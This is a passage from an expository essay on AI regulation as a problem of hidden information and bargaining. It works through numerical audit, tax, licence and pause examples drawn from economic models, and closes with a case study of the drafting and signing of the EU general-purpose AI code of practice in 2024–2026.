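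The mandate of depth 5 in the last row becomes the best uniform rule if the developer can leave. Suppose that withdrawing the model or moving abroad would cost the developer 40. A high-cost developer will put up with an audit only if 8*q* is at most 40, so the deepest mandate it accepts is 5, and the surplus falls to 45. If the government insisted on 7, the high-cost developer would leave, and the average surplus would be only 11.5. (This counts a departure simply as a loss of 40 to the developer. A departure that took a dangerous model off the market would look better, and one that left the model on sale from abroad without an audit would look worse.)

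Fees help less once the developer can leave. The government could require depth 6 and let developers reduce it to 4 for a fee of 8, which brings the high-cost developer's burden to exactly 40. The surplus would be 46, only 1 more than under the uniform rule.

Amador and Bagwell found a similar pattern for monopoly prices. When the regulator can't use payments, the best policy under certain conditions is a single price cap, set so that the firm with the highest cost just breaks even. Under other conditions, the regulator should set a lower cap and let the highest-cost firms shut down. A stricter audit mandate can likewise be better even if it drives out some developers. If nine developers in ten had low costs, a mandate of depth 8 that drove out the tenth would give an average surplus of 53.6, compared with 53 for a mandate of depth 5 that kept everyone.

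How much a developer would lose by leaving is also private information, and any developer would like officials to think the loss is small. Suppose a developer threatens to leave, and the government cannot tell whether it would lose 40 by leaving or so much that it would never go. If the government sets the mandate at 5 and the developer was bluffing, the government gives up a surplus of 4. If it sets the mandate at 7 and the threat was real, it gives up 33.5. It should therefore choose 7 only if it is about 90% sure that the developer is bluffing, so a threat to leave can weaken a rule even when officials think it is probably a bluff.

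### Taxes and compulsory tests when beliefs differ

A developer may also hide how dangerous it thinks its AI system is. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models this kind of secret. A single developer can sell an AI system to everyone at once or try it first on a limited number of users. A trial may produce public evidence about the harm the system does to non-users. The developer suffers its own share of this harm but ignores everyone else's, and it expects the harm to be no greater than the public expects.

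If the developer and the public held the same beliefs, a tax equal to the actual damage would make the developer act in the public interest. The tax fails when the developer is more optimistic than the public. Suppose a system will earn the developer 60, the public expects it to do 100 in damage, and the developer expects it to do 30. The developer expects to pay a tax of 30 and releases the system, although the public expects a net loss of 40.

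The government could instead tax the expected damage in advance and add a correction for the developer's optimism. But it would need to know how optimistic the developer is, and if asked, the developer will pretend to be pessimistic to lower its tax. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the best simple tax per licence sold, which has to suit the average developer, generally leads to trials of the wrong size.

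Limited liability adds to the problem, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose there is a 10% chance of damage worth 1,000 and the developer can lose no more than its revenue of 60. Its expected bill is 6, while the expected damage is 100, even if it agrees with the public about the risk. The model caps each period's tax at that period's sales. Under this cap, taxes on actual damage fail at both the trial and full release, while taxes on expected damage fail only at the trial.

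The policy that does work has two steps. The regulator first decides whether the system needs a trial and, if so, limits the number of users. After seeing the results, it either approves the system or orders its withdrawal. Every type of developer wants at least as many users as the regulator allows, so they all go up to the limit, and the regulator doesn't need to find out what the developer believes. The policy also works under limited liability because it does not depend on anyone paying for damage afterwards.

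This is an argument for compulsory testing, but it does not solve the problem of hidden costs. In the model, the right size for a trial depends on the public's beliefs, which the regulator knows, but the right depth in the audit example depends on the developer's cost, which the regulator does not know, so no single limit can be right for both types of developer. The model also treats the public's beliefs as the standard, so a wrongly alarmed regulator would hold back a useful system. It also assumes that the developer cannot conceal or distort trial results.

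### Licences that unsafe developers do not want

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* proposes a menu of licences for the case where the provider knows more than the regulator about how its model behaves. The provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence, which sets how much it may earn based on test evidence. A good menu attracts every provider that follows the rules and keeps out every provider that breaks them.

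For instance, suppose that the fee is 15 and that a provider may earn 250 if its model passes a test and nothing if it fails. If no unsafe model passes more than 6% of the time, an unsafe provider can expect to earn at most 15 and has no reason to enter. A provider whose model passes more often than that can expect a profit. An experiment with these amounts compared two image classifiers that had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. One had learned to rely on the background, since most waterbirds in its training pictures appeared over water, and its licence never earned back the fee. The other had been trained to cope with unusual backgrounds, and its licence reached the cap of 250.

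The main theorem is that such a menu exists only if every mixture of two forbidden patterns of behaviour is also forbidden and a technical condition on boundary cases holds. A checklist can easily violate the first condition. Suppose a model must score above 70 on each of two tests. One model scores 100 and 50, another scores 50 and 100, and both fail. A provider who sends each query to one of the two at random will average 75 on both tests and pass, without having improved either model. The regulator could forbid all such mixtures, but would then exclude some providers who do comply.

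The scheme also requires a regulator who can cap what a provider earns from its model. A company that wanted to be in the market for reasons other than those earnings, such as to impress investors, might still pay the fee and accept the loss.

### Rewards for exceeding the minimum

A minimum standard gives developers no reason to do more than the minimum. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* proposes that the regulator also randomly pair the models that meet the standard and reward the developer of the safer model in each pair, for example with a tax credit or faster review. Economists would call this an all-pay auction, because developers who lose do not get back what they spent on safety. Each developer privately knows how much deployment and the reward are worth to it.

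Suppose meeting the standard costs 20, and each developer values the reward at somewhere between 0 and 10, with all values equally likely. If every developer takes part, the bidding formula implies that one who values the reward at *v* will spend *v*²/20 above the minimum. A developer who values it at 10 therefore spends 25 in total, and one who values it at 5 spends 21.25. In simulations, the auction raised compliance by about 20% and participation by up to 15% compared with a plain minimum standard.

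But the model assumes that a given level of safety costs every developer the same, which removes the private information about costs that makes the audit menu necessary. The regulator must also be able to reduce safety to a single score and find a reward that companies of very different sizes want.

### Weak rules that reduce safety

Even with no private information, a rule can fail because it applies to the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer who builds a general-purpose system and a specialist who adapts it, for example for hospitals. They first bargain over how to divide the revenue. The developer then invests in safety, and the specialist can add more. Revenue rises with the safety of the final product, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

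In the simplest numerical case, the companies divide the revenue equally. Without any rule, each adds 0.25 of safety, for a total of 0.5, and earns 0.1875. If the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, the developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist will find it just worthwhile to do all the work. Safety then falls to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to 0.245 and the specialist's falls to about 0.005. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every version of their one-dimensional model in which both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak rule of this kind backfires.

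If the regulator requires at least 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the final product, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. Both companies wanted to invest more from the start, but neither could trust the other to do its part. The rule commits them both, which could explain why some companies ask for regulation. This result depends on customers paying more for a safer product. If the harm falls on other people, the companies may have nothing to gain from such a rule.

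### What the government keeps to itself

The only bargaining in these four models is between the two companies that share revenue. The government never negotiates with a developer and has no information that the developer lacks.

| Model | What the developer hides | How the parties settle the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Its beliefs about harm | The regulator sets taxes, or limits and approvals |
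| *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* | How its model behaves | The regulator offers a menu of licences |
| *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* | What deployment and the reward are worth to it | Developers compete under the regulator's rules |
| Laufer and colleagues | Nothing | The regulator sets minimums and two companies bargain over revenue |

This omission makes little difference if everyone expects the government to enforce its rules, but often they will not. Suppose the penalty for ignoring the depth-7 mandate is 80. The low-cost developer, whose audit costs 28, will comply if it thinks the chance of enforcement is at least 35%. The high-cost developer, whose audit costs 56, will comply only if it thinks the chance is at least 70%. If both put the chance at 50%, the high-cost developer will ignore the mandate, even if officials have privately decided to enforce it every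 time.

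## How offers, delay, threats and deadlines reveal information

Officials who have privately decided to enforce a mandate want developers to know it, and developers with high costs want officials to know about those costs. Saying so does little good, because a bluffing party would say the same thing. But each side can learn from what the other does during talks, such as which offers it refuses, how long it waits and what it threatens in public.

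### Offers when nothing is hidden

In the standard model of haggling, two parties know everything about each other. In Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie. The other player either accepts each proposal or refuses and carries on bargaining. They have no deadline, but both lose by waiting.

Suppose an audit is worth $50 million to the government and costs the developer $20 million, and both sides know this. They take turns making offers a week apart, and each week of delay takes 10% off the value of a deal to either side. If the developer goes first, it asks for $35.8 million and the government accepts, because it would gain no more by refusing. The government could offer $34.2 million a week later, which the developer would accept, but the government's gain of $15.8 million would then be worth $14.2 million today,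 the same as it gains by paying $35.8 million now. In general, if a dollar gained next week is worth *δ* dollars today, the side that makes the first offer keeps 1/(1 + *δ*) of the joint gain. As the time between offers shrinks, *δ* approaches 1 and the split approaches even.

In this model, a player's share shrinks as it becomes more impatient. If a week's delay reduces the value of a deal by 5% for the government and 20% for the developer, the government gets 79% of the gain even when the developer makes the first offer. Rubinstein also considers players who lose a fixed amount each round. If the player who proposes first loses less per round than the other, it gets the whole gain, however small the difference.

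Patient buyers seem to get lower prices in real haggling too. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) studied more than 25 million eBay listings in which a buyer made an offer below the asking price. Buyers who chose slower shipping, a rough sign of patience, tended to pay less. But while the players in Rubinstein's model always agree immediately, only a third of the eBay negotiations ended in immediate agreement, according to the paper's published version. Most of the others ended late or without a deal. Private information could explain both the delays and the failures to agree.

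### Delay as proof

Now suppose the audit costs the developer either 20 or 40, and only the developer knows which. If the government knew the cost and offers came quickly, the two sides would split the gain equally. A low-cost developer would receive 35 and a high-cost developer 45. The low-cost developer therefore has a reason to claim a cost of 40.

A high-cost developer can prove its claim by waiting. A low-cost developer gains 15 if it settles for 35 today, or 25 if it holds out for 45, so it will settle today only if waiting would reduce the value of the later deal by at least 40%. If the value falls by 5% a week, that takes ten weeks. After ten weeks without a settlement, the government can believe that the developer's cost is 40, and it pays 45. By then, the high-cost developer's gain and the government's gain have each fallen from 5 to 3. The audit still happens, but the delay has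 reduced their combined gain from 10 to 6.

The developer could try to prove that its cost is high by asking for a high price instead of waiting, but a low-cost developer can ask for the same price just as easily. A low-cost developer loses more by waiting, though, because it has a larger gain to postpone.

*Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Admati and Perry, 1987) analysed a model in which the parties choose how long to wait between offers. Bargainers in the model use delay to signal strength, even when offers can follow each other almost instantly. *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (Cramton, 1992) extended the idea to bargaining in which both parties have private information.

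In Cramton's model, both parties begin by saying nothing. As time passes, each becomes more pessimistic, because a party with a lot to gain would already have made an offer. Eventually the keener one makes an offer that reveals its position. The other either accepts, or waits longer to show that it deserves better terms and then makes a counter-offer, which the first party accepts. Every worthwhile deal eventually happens, after at most two offers. This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem because the parties still lose part of the gain, by agreeing late rather than by failing to agree. Cramton stresses that his model has many other equilibria, so this is only one way that rational parties might behave.

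What a delay shows depends on who loses money from it. In the audit example, waiting only postpones the gain from a deal. But if a developer cannot launch its model until the talks end, each week of talks costs it as much as a week's pause, so the developers that would lose most from a pause settle first. If such a developer says a one-month pause would ruin it and then lets the talks run for two months, its claim becomes less credible.

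Delay also works as a signal only if the other side stays in the talks. *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Wickelgren, 2009) found that a seller can do worse if it can stop bargaining and sell elsewhere, because this option can limit a low-valuation buyer's use of delay. An agency that could turn to a rival supplier might similarly leave before a developer could show that its costs are high.

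### When no offer is final

In the earlier audit example, the government gained 15 on average from a single offer of 20, which only the low-cost type accepted. If the government could offer again after a refusal, it would know that the developer's cost was 40 and could still gain 10 by offering 40. A low-cost developer that foresees this will also refuse 20.

Suppose the government makes an offer every week, and each week of delay again reduces both sides' gains from a deal by 5%. The low-cost developer will refuse anything below 39, because it can get 40 a week later. If the government offers 39 and then 40, it gains 10.25 on average, only slightly more than the 10 it would gain by offering 40 at once. If it could commit to waiting ten weeks between offers, it could offer 32 and then 40, and gain 12 on average.

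Economists call the general version of this the Coase conjecture, which Ronald Coase first described for a monopolist selling durable goods. Cramton reports that Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson proved it in 1986 for the case where one side has private information and responds to offers in the same way regardless of earlier events. As the time between offers shrinks, the uninformed side loses its bargaining power and the delay vanishes. Admati and Perry reach a different result because their bargainers can put off replying, and the other side cannot improve its offer in the meantime.

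The government loses money because it cannot commit to its last offer, but it gets a prompt audit from both types of developer. Officials who mainly want audits should not mind very much. But when dangers are hidden, repeated offers can do worse than a single one, as Deneckere and Liang showed.

### A risky demand

A party that makes a final demand has to decide how much risk to take. Suppose the government demands a pause and will sue if the developer refuses. The pause costs the developer either 1 or 3 a week, and only the developer knows which. The government gains 1 a week from the pause. A legal fight would cost the developer 12 and the government 6.

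The high-cost developer will accept up to 4 weeks and the low-cost developer up to 12. The government should therefore demand either 4 weeks, which both types accept, or 12, which only the low-cost type accepts. The high-cost type would reject anything in between, and the government would get fewer weeks from the low-cost type than if it had demanded 12.

If *q* is the probability that the developer is low-cost, demanding 12 weeks brings the government an average of

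12*q* − 6(1 − *q*) = 18*q* − 6.

This is more than the certain gain of 4 if *q* is above 10/18, or about 56%. If the government thinks the low-cost type is 70% likely, it demands 12 weeks and expects to gain 6.6. The talks then fail whenever the developer is the high-cost type, which is 30% of the time. In those cases, both sides would have preferred a three-week pause, because it would have cost the developer 9 instead of 12, and the government would have gained 3 instead of losing 6.

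Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used this kind of trade-off to explain how rational governments can go to war even when both would prefer some settlement. A state that doesn't know what war would cost its opponent may demand too much. Fearon proved that if the opponent's costs can take a continuous range of values, and the demanding state's own costs are low enough, its best demand always carries some risk of war.

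The pause example shows how the demanding side's own costs affect what it demands. If a lawsuit cost the government nothing, it would demand 12 weeks whenever *q* was above 33%, but if a lawsuit cost it 20, it would demand 12 weeks only when *q* was above 75%. Officials who do not pay for litigation from their own budgets may therefore take more risks than the government as a whole should.

Even the safe demand can be inefficient. A four-week pause costs the high-cost developer 12 and is worth only 4 to the government. Both would prefer the developer to skip the pause and instead provide something that costs it 8 and is worth 8 to the government, such as money for outside testing.

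### Cheap talk

The developer can't convince the government of what a pause costs just by stating a figure. If officials responded to a claim of 3 a week by asking for only four weeks, a low-cost developer would make the same claim, and officials would soon learn to ignore it. Economists call such statements cheap talk because they cost nothing to make and nobody can check them. Fearon showed that adding cheap talk to his model leaves the risk of war unchanged, as long as the demanding state does not choose its demand at random.

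In his example from July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted some bluster from St Petersburg.

Sometimes a party would lose an advantage by proving that it has one. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. Japan's army had far better intelligence and an effective plan of attack, but revealing the plan might have ruined it. A government with a strong legal argument may prefer to save it for court, and a developer may not want to show officials exactly where its security is weak. Outside evaluators can sometimes check such evidence without sharing all of it.

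Cheap talk can matter when it affects whether serious negotiations take place. Fearon cites a 1989 paper by Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons that shows how cheap talk might credibly signal a willingness to negotiate seriously, which then affects the terms.

In the example of the audit that costs the developer 20 or 40, suppose that a developer who tells officials it is keen on a deal is certain to get a meeting and an offer of 35. One who says it is not keen gets a meeting only half the time, but is then offered 45. Both types of developer do best by telling the truth. The low-cost developer gains 15 by saying it is keen and only 12.5 on average by saying it is not. The high-cost developer would lose money at 35, so it does better to say it is not keen and take the even chance of being offered 45.

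People may also be more honest than these models assume. *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2023) describes two pioneering laboratory studies, by Radner and Schotter (1989) and Valley and co-authors (2002), that varied whether pairs of bargainers could communicate. Both found evidence that communication can raise efficiency above the limit in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. This does not refute the theorem, which assumes that parties lie whenever lying benefits them. In other experiments, people disliked lying and revealed more than self-interest would justify. But in an experiment that resembled Akerlof's used-car market, communication made people suspicious and led to more bargaining failures. Officials asking a developer about hidden dangers may be in a similar position.

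Backus and colleagues tested communication outside the laboratory. On 23 May 2016, eBay's German site began letting people attach messages of up to 250 characters to their offers. Buyers using the mobile app could not do this, so the researchers could compare them with website users before and after the change. Of the 3.3 million negotiations they examined over eight weeks, 44% ended in a sale. Messages made a deal 8 percentage points more likely for those who used them, cutting their failure rate by 14%. The effect grew over the first four weeks, and the wording of sellers' messages gradually converged, which suggests that sellers were learning what worked.

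Only about 6% of the negotiations on the website included a message, and the average asking price was about $100. Company lawyers negotiating over a billion-dollar model may be more willing to exaggerate, or better at it.

### Threats and commitments

The pause example assumed that the government sues after the developer refuses. But at that point the government loses 6 by suing and nothing by dropping the matter, so a developer who understands this will refuse even a one-week pause.

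Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain by giving up some of its choices. Suppose a minister promises on television to sue any company that refuses a pause, and breaking the promise would do political damage worth 8. Suing would now hurt the minister less than backing down, so the developer has reason to believe the threat. The promise is a commitment, a step that makes it damaging or impossible to back down later.

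Fearon lists several ways states make threats believable, including mobilising troops, signing alliances and creating political costs at home for backing down. A threat conveys information only if a government unwilling to fight might not want to make it. Actions that raise the risk of a fight easily meet this condition, so trying to make a threat believable can make a fight more likely.

Both sides can make commitments. Suppose the minister has vowed to get a four-week pause and the company's chief executive has promised investors to accept no more than two weeks. If each made the promise before hearing of the other's, they may end up in court even though both would have accepted a three-week pause before making their promises. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) discusses how AI agents that bargain with each other could avoid this. An agent could demand everything if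 it can prove that the other would give in, and otherwise insist on only half. A government could similarly promise to sue unless the developer has already accepted some shorter pause. However, the model assumes that the agents have no private information and can make fully credible commitments.

In *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul assumed that each side has a small chance of being a stubborn type that never lowers its demand. A reasonable party then has a motive to imitate the stubborn type and hope that the other gives in first. If the two sides are alike, each demands 70% of the joint gain, and the gain loses 5% of its value each week of delay, then in equilibrium each gives in at a rate of a little under 4% a week. A reasonable party can expect only 30% of the gain, the same as it would have got by giving in on the first day.

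A party may also refuse a good deal to avoid looking weak in later disputes. Fearon notes that some explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. A developer that expects demands from dozens of American states might fight the first demand, even if it is only for a cheap audit. It might spend more on lawyers than the audit would cost, so officials should not conclude from its resistance that complying would be expensive.

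### Deadlines

A deadline can make an offer final. If everyone believes that talks will end on Friday, the government can offer the developer 20 on Friday afternoon and gain 15 on average, instead of the 10.25 it would get if it could keep making offers. But it again loses the audit whenever the developer's cost is 40.

Deadlines can also delay agreements. Suppose the government offers just over 20 on Monday. If every low-cost developer accepted, a refusal would prove that the cost was 40, and the government would raise its offer to 40 by Friday. Each low-cost developer would then do better by waiting. The government gains from keeping its final offer low on Friday only if at least half of the low-cost developers are still holding out. A last-minute agreement therefore doesn't prove that the developer found the terms hard to accept.

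The developer also has to believe that the deadline is real. When the Pentagon set one for Anthropic in 2026, the company had to judge what would happen after it passed. A statutory deadline is usually harder to move than one an official announces, and an official who has extended one deadline will find it harder to make the next one believable.

Some negotiations fail even when they reach a firm limit on offers. The 2018 eBay study covers a period when each side could make at most three offers. Backus and colleagues report that about 1.1% of negotiations reached the limit and most of those failed. Some of these buyers and sellers may have had no possible deal, but eBay thought others might succeed with more time and raised the limit to five offers in 2017.

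### Promises that nobody can enforce

In Fearon's second explanation for war, which does not involve private information, two sides may know exactly which settlement they would both prefer and still fight because one of them would later break the agreement.

Suppose a government and a fast-growing developer disagree over rules worth 100 a year for two years. If the government sues this year, it has a 70% chance of winning the full 200. By next year the developer will have more lawyers and more allies in the legislature, and the government's chance of winning will fall to 20%. A lawsuit costs each side 10.

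If the government sues now, it can expect 130 and the developer can expect 50. If it waits, the developer can concede at most 100 this year. Next year the developer will concede only 10, because the government could expect no more than that from suing. Waiting therefore brings the government at most 110, so it sues. Both would have been better off if the developer had conceded 100 this year and 40 next year, leaving the government with 140 and the developer with 60. But the government can't trust the developer to concede 40 next year, when 10 will be enough to prevent a lawsuit.

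Fearon describes two related problems. The first is that a concession can strengthen the other side in later talks. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union partly because it did not trust Stalin to stop there. A developer might likewise refuse officials a small technical concession because it would help them enforce a much larger demand. The second problem is the advantage of moving first. Fearon shows that no peaceful settlement can last if striking first improves a side's prospects by more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting. A developer that could publish its model's weights before a ban took effect might create a similar problem, because nobody could recall the weights.

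These problems are worst between states because no higher authority enforces their agreements. A developer can sign a contract that a court will enforce, which would prevent the lawsuit in the example above. Governments have more trouble binding themselves. A legislature can repeal the liability relief that persuaded a company to accept an audit, and a new administration may not honour its predecessor's informal understandings.

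Fearon's third explanation is that some issues cannot be divided, such as which prince takes a throne. He finds this less convincing, because the parties can usually add side payments, link the issue to another one, or take turns. A model launch can be divided too, because a developer can release the model to a few customers first. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible issues are really commitment problems. Two sides that cannot share a prize could toss a coin for it instead of fighting, but the loser might refuse to hand it over.

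### How much real bargaining loses

*The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) measures how often people miss deals that would have benefited both sides, using about 265,000 negotiations over used cars at American wholesale auctions. The buyers were car dealers, and the sellers were either dealers or companies such as banks and rental firms. Each car first went through an auction with a secret minimum price. If the highest bid fell short of the minimum, the seller and the highest bidder bargained by alternating offers.

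Larsen used the auction bids to estimate how much buyers privately valued the cars. The auction price served as the first offer, and he used sellers' responses to it to set upper and lower limits on their private values. He did not have to assume that the bargainers followed any particular strategy.

About 35% of the negotiations failed. In 17% to 24% of all negotiations, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did, but they didn't reach a deal. So in more than half of the failures, a deal would have made the two parties better off overall. These missed deals lost 12% to 23% of the possible gains.

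Larsen then compared actual bargaining with the best voluntary procedure. Under that procedure, private information would have cost only about $9 to $59 per negotiation. Actual bargaining over dealers' cars lost a further $377 to $1,123. Most of the loss therefore came from how people bargained. A better procedure could in principle have avoided it, though the best one may be too complicated to use.

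Fairness also affects how people bargain. Backus and colleagues found that eBay users often proposed the midpoint between their own last offer and the other side's. The other side was more likely to accept these offers than some that would have given it more money. If officials behave similarly, a developer could gain by starting with an extreme position, though officials who expected this could do the same.

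These percentages should not be applied directly to talks about AI safety. Car dealers negotiate repeatedly and know roughly what cars are worth, while a government might negotiate over a particular model only once. A developer who refuses an offer may also face a lawsuit or an order, whereas a dealer who refuses just keeps the car or the money. Coercion can widen the range of terms the developer would accept, as the threat of a lawsuit did in the pause example, but it can also make a failure to agree much worse for both sides.

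If the government orders a pause before negotiating, the developer loses revenue every week that the talks continue, while officials may lose very little. In Rubinstein's model, that would give the government most of the gain from an agreement. If a court suspends the order while it hears the case, the developer can launch its model and gains the advantage.

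## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2024–2026

In the European Union, the bargaining came after the legislation. The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and include the models behind chatbots. The Act only outlines many of these duties. Between October 2024 and July 2025, a group of independent experts wrote a code of practice to fill in the details, in consultation with developers, campaigners and governments. Each developer then had to decide whether to sign it.

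### What the Act requires and what the code adds

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must document it and have a policy for complying with copyright law under the EU AI Act. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce the dangers, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. These extra duties apply to models whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to the European Commission's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). The duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line.

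The code gives companies a voluntary way to prove that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

The Act applies whether or not a company signs the code, unlike in the earlier audit examples, where no deal meant no audit. In principle, a company that refuses to sign must meet the same safety requirements but prove its compliance another way. In practice, the code is more specific than the Act, so a company that uses its own methods may hope to persuade officials to accept less than the code specifies.

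### How the safety terms changed

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, picked 13 chairs and vice-chairs to write the code. It chose them for their expertise and independence, and none could have a financial interest in the outcome. They received 427 submissions before they began drafting and 354 responses to their first draft, and held separate workshops for developers, according to the Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

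Three safety terms became milder between the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and the second draft that December:

| Term | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient independent expert testing" of models with systemic risk | Outside assessment only if the company cannot show that the model adds no risk beyond models already on sale, or if it lacks the expertise to assess the risk itself |
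| Safety report to the AI Office | Before release | By the day of release, with encouragement to send it two weeks earlier |
| Near-misses | Companies report them | The code encourages companies to report them |

Outside testing caused the most argument. Developers told the experts that few assessors were ready for the work, that mandatory assessment could be unnecessary and onerous, and that it might turn into a system of advance approval. The last fear had some basis, because the first draft also asked companies to set out when their release decisions would need authorisation from outside bodies, such as the AI Office. Other participants wanted mandatory outside testing before any release.

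The experts could not check how much outside testing would really cost a developer, and they tied the exemption to evidence about the model instead. A company could skip the outside assessment by showing that its model was no riskier than those already on sale. This would be hard to show for a much more capable model, whatever the assessment would cost. The weakness is that the company judges the evidence first and has a reason to conclude that its new model resembles an old one.

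The second draft also let a company assess its own model if it had looked in good faith for a qualified outside assessor and found none. A company could reject an assessor's recommendations if it recorded the disagreement in its report to the AI Office.

Few respondents objected to outside research on models after release. Developers may therefore have minded delay and a possible veto more than scrutiny itself. They may also have objected less because tests are easier to arrange once customers can use the product.

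Both camps still had complaints about the third draft of March 2025. Industry bodies criticised its rules on copyright and transparency and its "burdensome" external risk assessments, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the safeguards had weakened since the first draft, though she acknowledged that companies would now find it harder to exempt themselves from outside assessment.

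The final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) appeared on 10 July. It requires independent external evaluation by default, with two exemptions (Wikipedia, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). A model is exempt if it is at least as safe as a comparable existing one, and a company is exempt if it has searched for qualified evaluators without success. Developers gained these exemptions after the first draft, but those who wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary did not succeed.

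The Act had called for a finished code by 2 May 2025, but the experts missed that date by more than two months. The duties still began on 2 August, so companies had about three weeks to read the final text and decide whether to sign it.

### Who signed and who refused

By 1 August 2025, 26 companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic also signed. The Commission's September 2026 list had 21 full signatories, plus Elon Musk's xAI, which had signed only the safety and security chapter. Large Chinese developers such as Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed.

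OpenAI called the code a workable way to meet European rules and expand in the region, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Before Microsoft signed, its president, Brad Smith, said the company welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry (quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*). Mistral signed even though it had recently joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the whole AI Act.

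Meta said on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Kroet (2025) reported. He also argued that the code would hold back AI development in Europe and hurt European businesses.

Two weeks later xAI said it supported AI safety and would sign the code's safety and security chapter, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. Outlook Business (2025) reported that the company considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful. Because xAI agreed to sign only the safety chapter, it must prove in some other way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

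### Signing as a choice from a menu

The best menu in the earlier audit example paid a developer more for a deeper audit. The code offers signatories lighter supervision instead of money. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the Commission concentrates on checking whether signatories follow the code. The Commission also promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith if they needed time to carry out every measure.

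A company that doesn't sign must explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing each one with the code's measures. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect smaller fines. Companies can opt out of individual chapters, but they then lose the benefits for those chapters.

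Suppose that a company has to spend an extra €10 million on explanations and answers for safety if it stays out of the safety chapter, and another €10 million if it stays out of the other two, which for simplicity it signs or refuses together. Four imaginary companies might face these costs, in millions of euros, with the extra 10 already included under "own methods":

| Company | Safety: code | Safety: own methods | Copyright and transparency: code | Copyright and transparency: own methods | Cheapest choice |
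|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 25 | 5 | 15 | Sign everything |
| B | 60 | 40 | 5 | 15 | Sign all but the safety chapter |
| C | 20 | 25 | 50 | 40 | Sign only the safety chapter |
| D | 60 | 40 | 50 | 40 | Sign nothing |

Whether a company signs depends on the difference between the cost of following the code and the cost of complying another way, and an outsider who sees only the signature cannot work out either one. If Company B's own safety methods cost 65 instead of 40, it would sign the safety chapter, even though safety would then be more expensive for it. Mistral may likewise have faced high costs and signed because it thought any other way of complying with the Act would be worse.

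Company A saves 15 by signing everything, so it would refuse if a public stand against the code were worth more than 15 to it. It would also leave the safety chapter if it expected the AI Office to ask no questions, because the extra 10 would disappear and its own safety methods would cost 15, compared with 20 under the code.

Companies had some reason to doubt that the AI Office would ask many questions. Only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, which found the office's planned staff and budget too small for its task. In the summer of 2025, companies also could not know how hard the Commission would press them once its powers began a year later.

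Signing is also a weak commitment. A signatory may withdraw at any time, and the early leniency made signing less risky for a company that was slow to comply. A company that planned to do very little could have signed, benefited from the leniency in the first year and then left, though its departure would probably have drawn questions.

The code may have required few changes from some companies. In July 2026 OpenAI described how its existing safety work matched the code (Daws, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, 2026). A developer that needed few changes resembles Company A, though a company can change its practices to fit a code and then describe the match as natural.

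### Did Meta refuse because of safety costs?

Meta may have refused because the safety measures are expensive for it, as they are for Company D, or because it objected to something else. An objection to the copyright chapter alone is not a convincing explanation, because Meta could have signed only the safety chapter and received the benefits for that part, as xAI did. It still can, since the Commission set no deadline for signing.

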